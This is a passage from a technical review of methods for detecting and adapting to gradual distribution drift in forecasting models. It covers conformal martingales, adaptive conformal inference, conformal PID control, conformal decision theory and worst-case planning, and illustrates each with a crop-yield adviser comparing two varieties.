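An adviser can improve its forecasts well before it has proof of a decline. A line fitted to N harvests predicts the next one better than their average once the true decline exceeds one standard error, which takes 11 harvests for A. Even earlier, averaging fewer harvests carries little risk. If A were stable, averaging six harvests instead of twelve would add only 0.06 t/ha to the typical error, less than the amount by which it reduces the error when A is declining.

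Waiting for statistical proof of change is a poor way to decide when to stop using old data. A significance test assumes "no change" until the evidence against it is strong, and that assumption is hard to justify for a heat-sensitive crop in a climate already known to be warming. The adviser should use a short window or a partial trend from the start. Alarms are more useful for deciding when to take costly steps, such as replacing the model or calling in an agronomist.

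### Bets against "nothing has changed"

Repeating the two-standard-error test after every harvest will eventually produce a false alarm even if nothing ever changes, because each test is another chance of one. CUSUM will also produce false alarms eventually, although they can be rare.

Statisticians can avoid this by imagining a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and the bets are fair if the claim is true, so no strategy can then be expected to make money. The chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches c units is then at most 1/c. An adviser that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks.

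A conformal test martingale applies this idea without assuming a bell curve or any other distribution. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain the procedure. Each observation gets a score for how strange it is, such as the size of the forecast's error. The p-value is the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the scores could have come in any order, so the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler then multiplies the current wealth by

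$$1 + \epsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

where ε is −1 for a bet on low p-values, 1 for a bet on high ones and 0 for no bet. A gambler who bets on strange observations gains almost 50% when the strangest one so far arrives, and loses almost 50% when the most ordinary one does. The gambler must choose each bet before seeing the observation, but can learn from earlier ones.

If the adviser knows the original distribution of A's yields exactly and always bets on low harvests, its wealth typically reaches 20 after about 19 harvests. CUSUM needed 15 with the same knowledge. Betting takes about four years longer because its guarantee covers all future years.

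#### When new data become the reference

In the standard method, every new observation joins the reference that later ones are ranked against. After a change, the reference gradually fills with changed data, so new observations like them look normal. In year 20, A yields 1.0 t/ha less than at the start but only 0.53 t/ha less than the average of all its earlier harvests, so this contamination hides almost half the decline.

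Conformal martingales can miss even sudden changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, ran them 50 times on a shift that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. When the shift came at the start, the martingales' wealth did not grow, because all the incoming data came from the same distribution. When the shift came a little later, the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of the runs.

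One remedy is to keep the reference fixed, but any chance error in it then affects every later comparison. If the reference harvests happened to be unusually good, ordinary new ones will keep looking bad. Shaer and colleagues addressed this in 2026 by deducting an amount from every bet, large enough to cover the likely error in the reference.

Two methods from autumn 2026 improve on this. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replace the tax with an exact calculation. A reference of n values divides the number line into n+1 slots. If nothing has changed, and N of the first t−1 new values fell in a given slot, the chance that the next one does too is

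$$\frac{1+N}{n+t}$$

With six reference harvests, the chance that the first new harvest is worse than all of them is 1/7. If four of the first five new harvests are worse than all six, the chance that the sixth new harvest will be too is 5/12. A run of bad harvests may mean that yields have fallen, or that the reference contained no bad year. The gambler bets against these corrected odds.

Kuang and Xia tested the method on nine artificial shifts, three of them gradual. It needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than the taxed method to reach an 80% detection rate, and 11% to 42% fewer than the standard one. In the gradual cases, the average moved by 0.015 to 0.05 standard deviations per observation. A declines faster, by 0.1 standard deviations per harvest, but the tests had 1,000 reference values.

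A small reference sample limits any such method. Suppose A's yield fell once by 0.5 t/ha and stayed at the lower level. Kuang and Xia derive a bound for tests that assume nothing about the distribution of yields. With six reference harvests and a 5% false-alarm limit, such a test has at most a 79% chance of ever detecting the fall. This holds even with unlimited new harvests, because they can't show what yields were like before the fall.

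Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, address changes that come late. The tax slowly drains the gambler's wealth before a change, and the gambler must win it back afterward. In their simulations, the taxed method's median delay rose from 24 observations for an immediate shift to 216 for one after 4,000 quiet observations. Liu and colleagues divide the initial stake among many gamblers who start at different times and hold cash until then. After the same quiet period, their method detected 90% of shifts within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the taxed method. Their theory assumes one lasting change to a new distribution, although they also ran experiments with gradual drift.

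### Alarms only for harmful change

A test that detects any change will eventually raise an alarm in a warming climate, even if the forecasts are still good. WATCH, a system built by Prinster and colleagues, is designed to ignore changes that a model can handle. It runs two martingales, one on the inputs alone and one on the model's errors. When the first detects a change, WATCH gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new inputs. If the errors still look abnormal after this correction, WATCH raises an alarm.

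The pair also helps identify the cause of an alarm. An alarm suggests concept drift if the inputs have not changed, and covariate shift too extreme for reweighting to correct if they have.

In a test on US medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after the 500th case, which made prediction easier. The standard martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH did not, and it narrowed its prediction intervals while keeping their 90% coverage. In an image test, WATCH raised no alarm while the researchers moderately brightened some of the pictures, but it did once most were severely altered.

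On three other tests with harmful changes, WATCH took 116 to 190 cases on average to raise an alarm, while a method that tracks the model's losses directly took 537 to 803. The standard martingale was as fast as WATCH, so WATCH's reweighting prevents needless alarms without speeding up necessary ones.

On a farm whose model uses temperature, such a system could run without raising an alarm as long as the records contain enough similarly hot summers. Its diagnosis of the cause would be less dependable, because if summers became hotter while a new fungus also spread, both martingales could react and WATCH would attribute the whole problem to the heat.

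#### Using guessed labels

A model's losses are the most direct evidence of harm, but measuring them requires true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines a few true labels with a second model's guesses for the many unlabelled cases. The monitor estimates the average loss from the guesses, then corrects this estimate by the difference between true and guessed losses on the cases with true labels. The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the guesses are poor, though poor guesses make it noisier. For crops, satellite estimates of yield could serve as the guesses and weighed harvests as the true labels.

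In an image test, the team gradually added noise to the pictures and gave the monitor one true label and 15 guessed ones per step. The average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 when the monitor used only the true labels. A method with no true labels raised no alarm. In a second test, a language model faced increasingly hard questions. Its error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with guessed labels and 530 without them. The guessed labels therefore shortened a delay of 200 to 250 steps by 30 to 40 steps. The team had set the overall limit on false alarms at a generous 25%.

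The monitor also averages the loss since deployment. Under steady drift, that average rises only half as much as the current loss. If a farm tolerated an average shortfall of 0.3 t/ha in A, the average would reach that limit in year 12, when the current shortfall was already 0.6 t/ha.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test instead whether the risk has exceeded a tolerated level r at any one time. After each case, their test multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(z − r), where z is the latest loss and λ is the stake. The bound on false alarms holds for any kind of shift, but the test needs the true label of every case.

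### Retraining without an alarm

Gower-Winter and colleagues question whether detectors are worth using. They compared learners on 11 data streams of 1,600 to 581,012 observations each, including electricity prices, weather and insect recordings. The strongest drift-aware learner was an adaptive random forest, which replaces individual trees when its detectors signal a change. They compared it with two ordinary random forests retrained at fixed intervals, one on only the latest batch and the other on all the data so far.

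The adaptive forest was the most accurate method on only three of the 11 streams, even though it could update after every observation. When the researchers made it wait for batches like the other methods, the forest trained on all the data beat it on eight streams, and the forest trained on the latest batch beat it on seven. At least one of these two ordinary forests beat it on every stream, but a user would have to choose between them beforehand.

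Training on all the data usually worked better than training on only the latest batch, but not when the change was incremental. On insect recordings with incremental drift, a forest trained on the latest batch was right 58.4% of the time, compared with 55.0% for one trained on all the data and 19.3% for one that was never retrained.

Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that drift detection is "ill-posed", and they have good grounds for part of this claim. Whether a detector reports a change depends on how it divides the data, and in real data streams nobody knows when changes happened, so nobody can check most alarms. Better accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove the alarm was right, because retraining on recent data often helps anyway.

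But some tests for change are still meaningful. The false-alarm guarantee of a conformal martingale depends only on what happens when nothing changes, so it holds even if nobody ever learns when a real change occurred. The experiment measured average accuracy with plenty of labels, so it does not show that retraining can replace alarms wherever mistakes do serious harm. A retrained model still lags behind steady drift, and users cannot tell from the retraining how far behind it is. Gower-Winter and colleagues still see a purpose for detection, and they want detectors to show where and how the data are changing.

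### Hospitals, where labels are plentiful

Hospitals can check predictions against thousands of outcomes a year. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on the next nine years. All seven came to overestimate risk, but a monitor that checked only how well they ranked patients by risk would have missed this, because the ranking stayed about as good. The overestimate kept growing in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

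In a follow-up, *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* (2020), Davis, Greevy and colleagues update a model's calibration curve as outcomes arrive and use adaptive windows to detect when the errors grow. With each alarm, the method also selects recent data for retraining. In simulations, most of that data came from after the change.

An alarm alone does not show how much new data retraining needs. For sudden changes, *When to Retrain after Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes a test that delays retraining until similar conditions in the new data reliably lead to similar next steps. Steady drift, however, provides no settled stretch of new data to wait for.

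Slow change is much easier to detect when there are many patients. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10% for 10,000 patients in a year, and the true rate has fallen to 9%. The standard error of the observed rate is about 0.3 percentage points, so the expected difference after a single year is more than three standard errors.

Pooling records from many farms would help much less than pooling records from many patients, because neighbouring farms have the same weather, while patients' outcomes are nearly independent. If the weather noise on any two farms has a correlation of 0.5, averaging over any number of farms reduces the noise by at most 30%. A's decline would still take 14 harvests to reach two standard errors, instead of 17.

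## Safety margins that widen after errors

A drift detector can take decades to raise an alarm when it gets data from only one harvest a year. An adviser can respond sooner by widening its forecast range after each harvest that falls outside the range, and narrowing it while harvests stay inside. This method requires no theory of how the climate is changing, but it widens the range only after a forecast has missed.

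### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction turns any forecast into a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated frequency, called its coverage. In the simplest version, the adviser takes n past harvests that it did not use to fit the forecast and records how far off each forecast was. For a 90% interval, it sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.9(n+1), rounded up. With 30 errors, that is the 28th. The interval extends by that error on either side of the new forecast. A 90% interval needs at least nine past errors, because with fewer the position is beyond the end of the list.

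The coverage follows from the same ranking argument as conformal martingales. If the harvests are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new error has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the chosen one.

Under steady drift, new errors tend to be larger than old ones, so the argument fails. Suppose the adviser always forecasts 8.0 t/ha for variety A, with a margin of 0.82 t/ha that gives 90% coverage in year 0. Coverage falls to 74% in year 10 and 36% in year 20.

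If the adviser forecasts with the six-year mean instead, the errors stop growing because the lag is constant. A margin calculated from that forecast's past errors continues to cover about 90% of harvests. But the forecast is still 0.18 t/ha too high, so harvests fall below the interval about four times as often as above it.

Crop researchers have used conformal intervals without protection against drift. *Smart sensing-enabled risk-aware nitrogen prescriptions via conformal profit bounds for precision agriculture* calculates yield intervals to help choose fertilizer rates and assumes that past and future fields are exchangeable.

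### Adjusting the error rate

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple correction. The user sets a target error rate a, such as 0.10 for 90% coverage. The method, known as ACI, builds each interval with a working error rate $a_t$ and changes it after every outcome:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + g\,(a - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here err is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). The step size is g. A lower working rate gives a wider interval.

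With a target of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. The table shows the effect of consecutive misses. The margins are in t/ha and are calculated for errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Misses in a row | Working error rate | Margin on each side | Hits needed to return to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.82 | 0 |
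| 1 | 0.055 | 0.96 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 1.29 | 18 |
| 3 | −0.035 | Unlimited | 27 |

Once the working rate falls below zero, ACI returns an interval that covers every possible yield, because no interval can miss less than 0% of the time. An adviser with only 30 past errors may reach an unlimited interval after two misses, because the position rule above already requires one when the error rate is below 1/31.

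An interval that covers everything can't support a choice between two varieties, so it is a natural signal for the adviser to stop acting alone. It can then recommend the fallback, variety B, or pass the decision to a person. A sound forecast rarely triggers this signal quickly. The chance that it misses the next three harvests is about one in 18,000 (0.10 × 0.055 × 0.010), compared with about 10% for an adviser that still forecasts 8.0 when A's expected yield has fallen to 7.0. Three misses spread over nine years also push the rate below zero, and they are more likely to happen by chance than three in a row.

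The signal to resume is much less reliable. An unlimited interval contains every possible outcome, so every harvest counts as a hit, and the working rate returns to zero after seven harvests even if the forecast is as bad as before. An adviser that has handed over its decisions should therefore keep recording its forecast errors and resume only when they shrink.

### What the guarantee is worth after 20 harvests

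Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches the target in the long run, however the data change. After T outcomes,

$$\left|\frac{\text{misses}}{T} - a\right| \le \frac{\max(a_1,\,1-a_1) + g}{gT}$$

where $a_1$ is the starting rate. With the settings above and 20 yearly harvests, the right side is 0.95. The bound therefore allows any miss rate from 0 to 100%. To guarantee a rate within five percentage points of the target, the adviser would need 380 harvests.

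The rule's arithmetic allows at most four misses in 20 years, a tighter limit than this formula gives. But in the worst case, all four ordinary intervals miss and the other 16 are unlimited. Recorded coverage is then 80%, even though every informative interval was wrong.

A larger step strengthens the guarantee but makes the intervals less useful. With a step of 0.5, the bound after 20 harvests falls to 0.14, but a single miss makes the next seven intervals unlimited.

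Some of this loss is unavoidable. In a stable climate, a calibrated 90% interval misses twice in 20 years on average, and chance typically moves that count up or down by about 1.3. A rule that keeps the count closer to the target than chance would has to distort good intervals. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that a long-run guarantee adds no loss, in terms of growth rates, if the permitted deviation shrinks no faster than 1/√T. ACI's bound shrinks as 1/T, and with a constant step its intervals keep fluctuating even when nothing changes. Gui and colleagues propose using ordinary conformal intervals and adjusting them only when needed to keep the miss count within its limits.

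With plenty of data, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) often does much better than its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès used it with a step size of 0.005 to predict vote totals in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night in 2020. Coverage stayed near the 90% target throughout, although the guarantee allowed it to be off by six percentage points by the end. Fixed intervals failed as the count moved west. ACI also coped with stock volatility during the 2008 financial crisis.

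Weather forecasters can use the method because they get new outcomes every day. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) applied it to GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, the ensemble version of ECMWF's AI model. They corrected temperature and rainfall forecasts for 2022 to 2024 at each grid point, adjusting the ranges only after outcomes were known. The original ranges were usually too narrow. After correction, average coverage came within one percentage point of the target within days, while a standard score for the whole forecast hardly changed. The method adjusts only the width of a range, so it can't fix a forecast that is too cold.

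### Failures in the hottest years

ACI guarantees coverage only on average over all years. Suppose one summer in ten is very hot, and the forecast interval misses the outcome in every hot summer and in no other. Average coverage is exactly 90%. ACI widens the interval after each hot summer, then narrows it over the next nine mild ones. The working rate is back at 0.10 by the next hot summer, so the farm gets extra protection only in mild years, when it doesn't need it.

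Asch and colleagues found this weakness in weather forecasts. The original ranges did worse than they did overall on days when temperature or rainfall was above the 95th percentile for the place and date. The correction helped with extreme heat but left coverage imperfect, and it made little difference for extreme rain.

A small rice trial shows the same problem. *Nine Coupled Irrigation–Agronomic Treatments for Water-Saving Rice Production on Albic Soil* reports 95% conformal intervals that contained 24 of 27 yields. All three misses came from the same treatment, so the intervals contained none of that treatment's yields.

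Misses can also come in runs. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (Mariya, 2026) tested ACI and several other methods on global temperature forecasts for 2019 to 2021. ACI's average coverage was 90%, but a miss at one location was followed by another there the next day 38% of the time for forecasts five days ahead, and 43% of the time for forecasts ten days ahead. If the misses had been spread randomly over time, the rate would have been about 10%. The fixed intervals had almost the same runs of misses, so adapting did little to break them up. One likely reason is that unusual weather lasts for days, while the result of a five-day forecast takes five days to arrive.

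The adviser could calculate a separate margin for hot summers. In Mariya's test, separate intervals for each season gave a 4 to 6% better score on a measure that rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses. But a 90% interval needs at least nine past errors, and if one summer in ten is hot, collecting nine errors from hot summers would take about 90 years.

A more practical method is to divide each error by the size the adviser expects in such conditions. The interval then widens before a hot summer instead of after it. Gibbs and Candès did this with stocks, dividing each error by the predicted volatility. Without that step, coverage fluctuated much more. For a farm, the expected size of errors in extreme heat would probably have to come from field trials or hotter districts.

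### Forecasting the errors

If errors grow in a predictable way, the adviser can widen the interval in advance. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, build on the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard engineering device for holding a quantity at a set level. Their method has three parts:

- **Quantile tracking** changes the margin itself after each outcome, instead of the working error rate. With a step of η, a miss widens the margin by 0.9η and a hit narrows it by 0.1η, so a run of misses doesn't make it unlimited.
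- **Error integration** adds a correction based on the total excess of misses so far. The correction grows sharply, and eventually without limit, as the excess grows.
- **Scorecasting** uses a second model to forecast how large the next margin needs to be.

Together, the margin q for the next outcome is

$$q_{t+1} = \hat{q}_{t+1} + r_t\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\mathrm{err}_i - a)\right)$$

where q̂ is the forecast margin and r the correction for past misses.

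Variety A shows what the forecast adds under a steady trend. Suppose the adviser still forecasts 8.0 t/ha and wants a lower limit that harvests fall below one year in ten. The margin it needs grows by 0.05 t/ha a year. With quantile tracking alone, the margin can keep growing only if misses exceed the target. The average yearly change in the margin is η times the excess miss rate, so once the margin keeps pace with a trend of v a year,

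$$\text{miss rate} = a + \frac{v}{\eta}$$

With η at 0.5 t/ha, harvests fall below the limit in 20% of years, twice the 10% target. The long-run guarantee for quantile tracking assumes that errors stay within fixed bounds, so it does not apply while errors keep growing. The rate returns to 10% if the second model predicts the yearly growth correctly, but is 14% if it predicts growth of 0.03 instead of 0.05.

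The second model has to extrapolate from a few noisy harvests, just as a trend line fitted to the yields would. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that when errors have no predictable pattern, the second model adds noise and can make the intervals wider and less reliable. The second model is most useful when the user can't retrain the original forecaster or has information that the forecaster lacks.

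The main example from Angelopoulos and colleagues uses extra information from other states. The intervals in the official US forecasts of COVID-19 deaths four weeks ahead contained the true number for California 82% of the time, slightly above the 80% target, but they missed it in 8 of 10 weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21. Training the second model on forecast errors, cases and deaths from all 50 states, many of which had the wave at about the same time, cut the misses in those weeks to three. Over the whole period, coverage rose to 86% and the intervals were 37% wider on average. A farm could similarly use this season's errors from districts that harvest earlier.

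In a test on electricity demand in New South Wales, the prediction intervals from PID control and adaptive conformal inference (ACI) both contained the actual demand about 90% of the time. With a neural network as the forecaster, at least a tenth of ACI's intervals were infinitely wide, and its median interval was more than twice as wide as PID control's. The network was retrained only once a day, which left a daily pattern in its errors that PID control's second model could learn.

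### Adjusting the action instead

A wider interval protects the farm only if it changes what the farm does. Conformal decision theory, introduced by Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, skips the interval and adjusts the caution of the action itself. The user arranges the possible actions from cautious to bold along a scale λ, sets a tolerable average loss ε and updates λ after each outcome:

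$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t)$$

The latest loss ℓ is between 0 and 1. Losses above the limit make the next action more cautious, and smaller ones make it bolder. After t rounds, the average loss is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}$$

This holds however the world changes, provided that there is a safe setting, λ_safe, at or below which the average loss over any K rounds always stays within the limit.

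Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. In one, a robot had to cross a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from real video. The target was an average distance of two metres from the nearest person. At the three fastest learning rates, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision, though it came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone. At a slower rate, it hit a person. A robot that used ACI to draw regions around pedestrians' predicted positions took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every setting. ACI enlarged the regions after any prediction error, even one about someone far from the robot's path.

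When ACI's regions became unlimited, the robot stopped, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it. An unlimited region is a good reason to stop trusting the forecast, but doing so is safe only if the fallback action is safe. A farm's fallback, for example, has to be a crop, because planting nothing leaves it with no harvest.

In another simulation, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt. The method adjusted the belt's speed so that at most 5% of grasps failed, and matched a controller that was given the failure rates beforehand. An upper-confidence rule that maximised successful grasps picked up more items, but more than 5% of its grasps failed.

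The third simulation traded a stock for five years with a permitted loss of 25% a year. The method kept losses at the limit with both good and bad predictions. But it lost the full permitted amount even when the predictions were worse than useless, because it does not become more cautious while losses are tolerable. Users should therefore set the limit at a loss they would accept as the actual result.

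On the farm, λ could be the share of land planted with A, and a loss of 1 could mean an average yield below 6 t/ha, which the farmer accepts one year in ten. With η at 0.5, a bad year cuts A's share by 45 percentage points and each good year restores 5. If the farm starts with only A and planting only B is safe, the bound on the share of bad years is 25% after 20 years. B yields less than 6 t/ha in only about 2% of years, but the theorem holds only if the fallback keeps losses within the limit whatever happens, and a new disease could make B fail too.

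This rule would also switch too late. A's chance of yielding less than 6 t/ha doesn't reach 10% until about year 27, so most of the land would stay in A for several years after B became the better choice. The rule limits bad harvests, but Lekeufack and colleagues give no guarantee about the returns from its decisions.

If the farm grows some of each variety, it could instead define the loss as A's share of the land in years when A yields less than B, and zero in other years. Planting only B then gives zero loss, so a safe setting always exists. But with the same 10% limit, under year 10's conditions, the rule would settle at about 42% of the land in A, even though A still yields 0.5 t/ha more than B on average.

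## Plans that allow for the worst plausible drift

Conformal methods make an adviser more cautious after its forecasts have failed. An adviser can also be cautious beforehand, without forecasting the drift, if it has an upper limit on how fast conditions can change. It uses that limit to work out how bad each option could have become since someone last measured it, and plans for that worst case.

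### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose a trial station measured variety A's expected yield at 7.5 t/ha in year 10, and the adviser has had no results since. The adviser assumes that A can lose at most 0.1 t/ha a year and can't improve. So n years after the measurement, A's yield could be anything from 7.5 − 0.1n to 7.5 t/ha, and the set of possible worlds grows as the data ages. Variety B still yields 7.0 t/ha.

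The adviser has no probabilities for these worlds, so it can't compare average yields. Decision theory offers two well-known rules for this situation. Maximin picks the action with the best worst case. If u(a, w) is the yield of action a in world w, the rule solves

$$\max_a \min_w u(a,w)$$

Minimax regret compares each action with the best action in the same world, and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest:

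$$\min_a \max_w \left[\max_b u(b,w) - u(a,w)\right]$$

The two rules can lead to different choices. In year 18, A's yield could be anywhere from 6.7 to 7.5 t/ha. The maximin choice is B, because its yield of 7.0 is higher than A's worst case of 6.7. The minimax regret choice is A, because planting A would lose at most 0.3 t/ha (if its yield has fallen to 6.7), while planting B could lose 0.5 (if A's yield hasn't fallen at all). A actually yields 7.1 that year, so it is still slightly better than B.

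Maximin considers only the worst case, so it would choose B in year 18 even if A's best case were 20 t/ha. Minimax regret is flawed in a stranger way, because adding an option nobody would choose can change its result. Suppose the farm could also plant a heat-loving variety that yields 7.4 t/ha if A has fallen to 6.7, but only 6.0 if A has not fallen. Planting A could now yield 0.7 t/ha less than the new variety, while planting B would still yield at most 0.5 less than the best option, so the rule switches from A to B.

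### What early switching costs

A's worst case falls to B's level in year 15, five years after the measurement, so the maximin adviser plants B from year 16. The true yields don't cross until year 20, and the early switch loses the farm 0.5 t/ha in total. Switching in year 25, four years too late, would lose the same amount. The adviser that averages all of A's harvests switches so late that the farm loses 10.5 t/ha.

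The result depends on the assumed limit. The table shows when each rule switches to B and the total loss in t/ha up to the switch, or up to year 20 if the switch comes early. The true decline is 0.05 t/ha a year throughout.

| Assumed limit per year | Maximin switches in | Loss | Minimax regret switches in | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Year 31 | 2.75 | Year 51 | 23.25 |
| 0.05 | Year 21 | 0 | Year 31 | 2.75 |
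| 0.1 | Year 16 | 0.5 | Year 21 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Year 13 | 1.4 | Year 16 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Year 12 | 1.8 | Year 13 | 1.4 |

Minimax regret makes the same choices here as maximin would with half the limit, because it compares B with the midpoint of A's range. Its perfect result with a limit of 0.1 is luck, since the true decline is half that limit.

In this example, setting the limit too high loses little yield. Even an adviser that switched immediately, in year 11, would lose only 2.25 t/ha, whereas a limit set too low can lead to much larger losses, because the loss keeps growing until the adviser switches. But this comparison favors caution because A does decline. If A had stayed at 7.5, the maximin adviser would lose 0.5 t/ha every year from year 16, and without new results from A it would have no evidence of the mistake.

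The minimax-regret choice also depends on how far ahead the adviser must commit. Suppose it must fix the switching year in advance for a plan that runs from year 11 to year 40. If A never declines, each year of B yields 0.5 t/ha less than A would have, and these losses add up over a long plan. Under minimax regret, the adviser therefore delays the switch to year 27, which keeps total regret at or below 7.0 t/ha in every possible world. Under maximin, it would still switch in year 16.

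The farm's own records are a poor source for the limit. After ten harvests, an estimate of A's yearly decline has a standard error of 0.055 t/ha. An adviser that correctly estimated the decline at 0.05 and added two standard errors would allow for 0.16 and switch in year 14, losing 1.05 t/ha. A tighter limit has to come from other sources, such as field trials that measure how much yield falls with each degree of warming.

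Newer data reduce the yield lost to caution more than a better rule does. If the adviser could measure A's expected yield exactly every year, its worst-case estimate for A would be 0.1 t/ha below the last measurement. It would switch in year 20 and lose nothing. A single harvest is too noisy for this, but the adviser can take the six-year mean and subtract 0.35 t/ha, the most that A could have declined on average since those harvests. Ignoring noise, it then switches in year 17 and loses 0.3 t/ha. Without the subtraction, it would switch too late and lose the same amount.

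### Planning several steps ahead

Choosing a crop variety each year is a simple problem because this year's choice hardly limits next year's. In other problems, an action often determines which options are available later. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a glider planning a path through changing air. The standard model for such problems, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for every step. Their version lets the probabilities and rewards drift over time.

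They assume that the planner has an exact model of current conditions, called a snapshot, but doesn't know how conditions will change. They also assume a limit on the change per step, $L_r$ for rewards and $L_p$ for probabilities. They measure changes in probabilities with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved when turning one distribution into the other. Conditions t steps from now can differ from the snapshot by at most t times these limits.

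Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree-Search (RATS), treats nature as an opponent, much as a chess program treats the other player:

1. Starting from the current state, build a tree of all possible actions and the states they could lead to, down to a fixed depth.
2. Wherever nature determines the outcome, assume the worst rewards and probabilities that the limits allow.
3. Wherever the planner chooses, take the action with the highest value under those assumptions.
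4. Carry out the first action, get a new snapshot and start again.

The worst case in step 2 has a simple formula. If the snapshot gives an action an expected reward R and next-state probabilities p, then t steps ahead the planner uses

$$\hat{R} = R - (L_r + L_p)\,t, \qquad \hat{p} = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,p_{\text{worst}}$$

Here $p_{\text{worst}}$ puts all the probability on the worst possible next state. The weight λ is $L_p t$ divided by the distance between p and $p_{\text{worst}}$, capped at 1. For steps further in the future, the planner assumes lower rewards and assigns more probability to the worst next state. The adviser's 7.5 − 0.1n is the same calculation without any change of state.

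To make the search easier, RATS compares each future model only with the snapshot, not with the model one step before. The imagined opponent can therefore jump between extremes, which a real environment with the same limits could not do, so the plan may be more cautious than the limits require.

#### The bridge experiment

Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS in a small grid world with one goal to the left of the starting point and a closer one to the right. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into a hole. At first every move worked as intended. Over time, one or both routes became slippery, so that a step to the left or right could move the agent up or down instead.

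A planner that assumed the snapshot would stay correct always went right. It did well when only the left side became slippery and badly when the right side did. RATS always started toward the left goal, which was further away, because the shorter route could become dangerous. Its average result varied less from case to case, but it did worse than the snapshot planner when only the left side became slippery.

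When planners were compared on the average of their worst 5% of runs, RATS beat even a planner that knew exactly how the world would change. That planner maximised its average reward, so it accepted some risk of a bad fall in exchange for a better typical result.

The experiment shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence for how well it would work on larger problems. The number of branches grows exponentially with the depth of the search. With ten states and four actions, each additional step can multiply the work by 40. A shallower search has to estimate the value of everything beyond its last step. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, a planner that looks six steps ahead and assumes zero after that can be wrong by up to 5.3, out of a best possible total of 10. The experiment avoided this error because its grid was small enough for six steps to reach the end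 of every path.

The requirement for an exact snapshot is harder to meet on a farm. If the trial station's figure for A were 0.2 t/ha too high, the maximin adviser would switch in year 18 instead of year 16, and the true yield could be lower than the worst case the adviser had calculated. A safe plan has to subtract a margin for measurement error as well as one for drift.

### Forecasting how well a policy will work

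A limit on how fast the environment changes can also be too loose to help. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, show how much a small change can affect a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in each situation. Let γ be the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay, and let rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the transition probabilities for each action change by a total of ε between one episode and the next, the policy's expected total reward can change by as much as

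$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon$$

With γ at 0.99 and ε at only 0.001, performance can change by up to 9.9, when the largest possible total reward is 100. In one example, it changes by the full amount, so no better general bound exists. A planner that allowed for this much change would rarely find a policy worth trying.

Chandak and colleagues therefore make an assumption about performance instead. They suppose that each policy's results follow a smooth curve over time, apart from independent noise, and that this curve continues into the future. Their method, SPIN, starts with a policy that users already trust, such as a doctor's initial prescription. It replaces that policy only if another is likely to do better in a future episode:

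1. Divide the past episodes into a training set and a test set.
2. Estimate how a new policy would have performed in each past episode. If it would have chosen the recorded actions twice as often as the policy then in use, the result counts double.
3. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to the future episode.
4. Use the training set to find the policy whose forecast has the highest lower confidence limit.
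5. On the test set, forecast both that policy and the trusted one. Switch only if the new policy's lower limit is above the trusted policy's upper limit.

The last step needs a forecast for the trusted policy too, because its performance may be drifting. The final test needs separate data because a search through many policies will find some that look good by chance.

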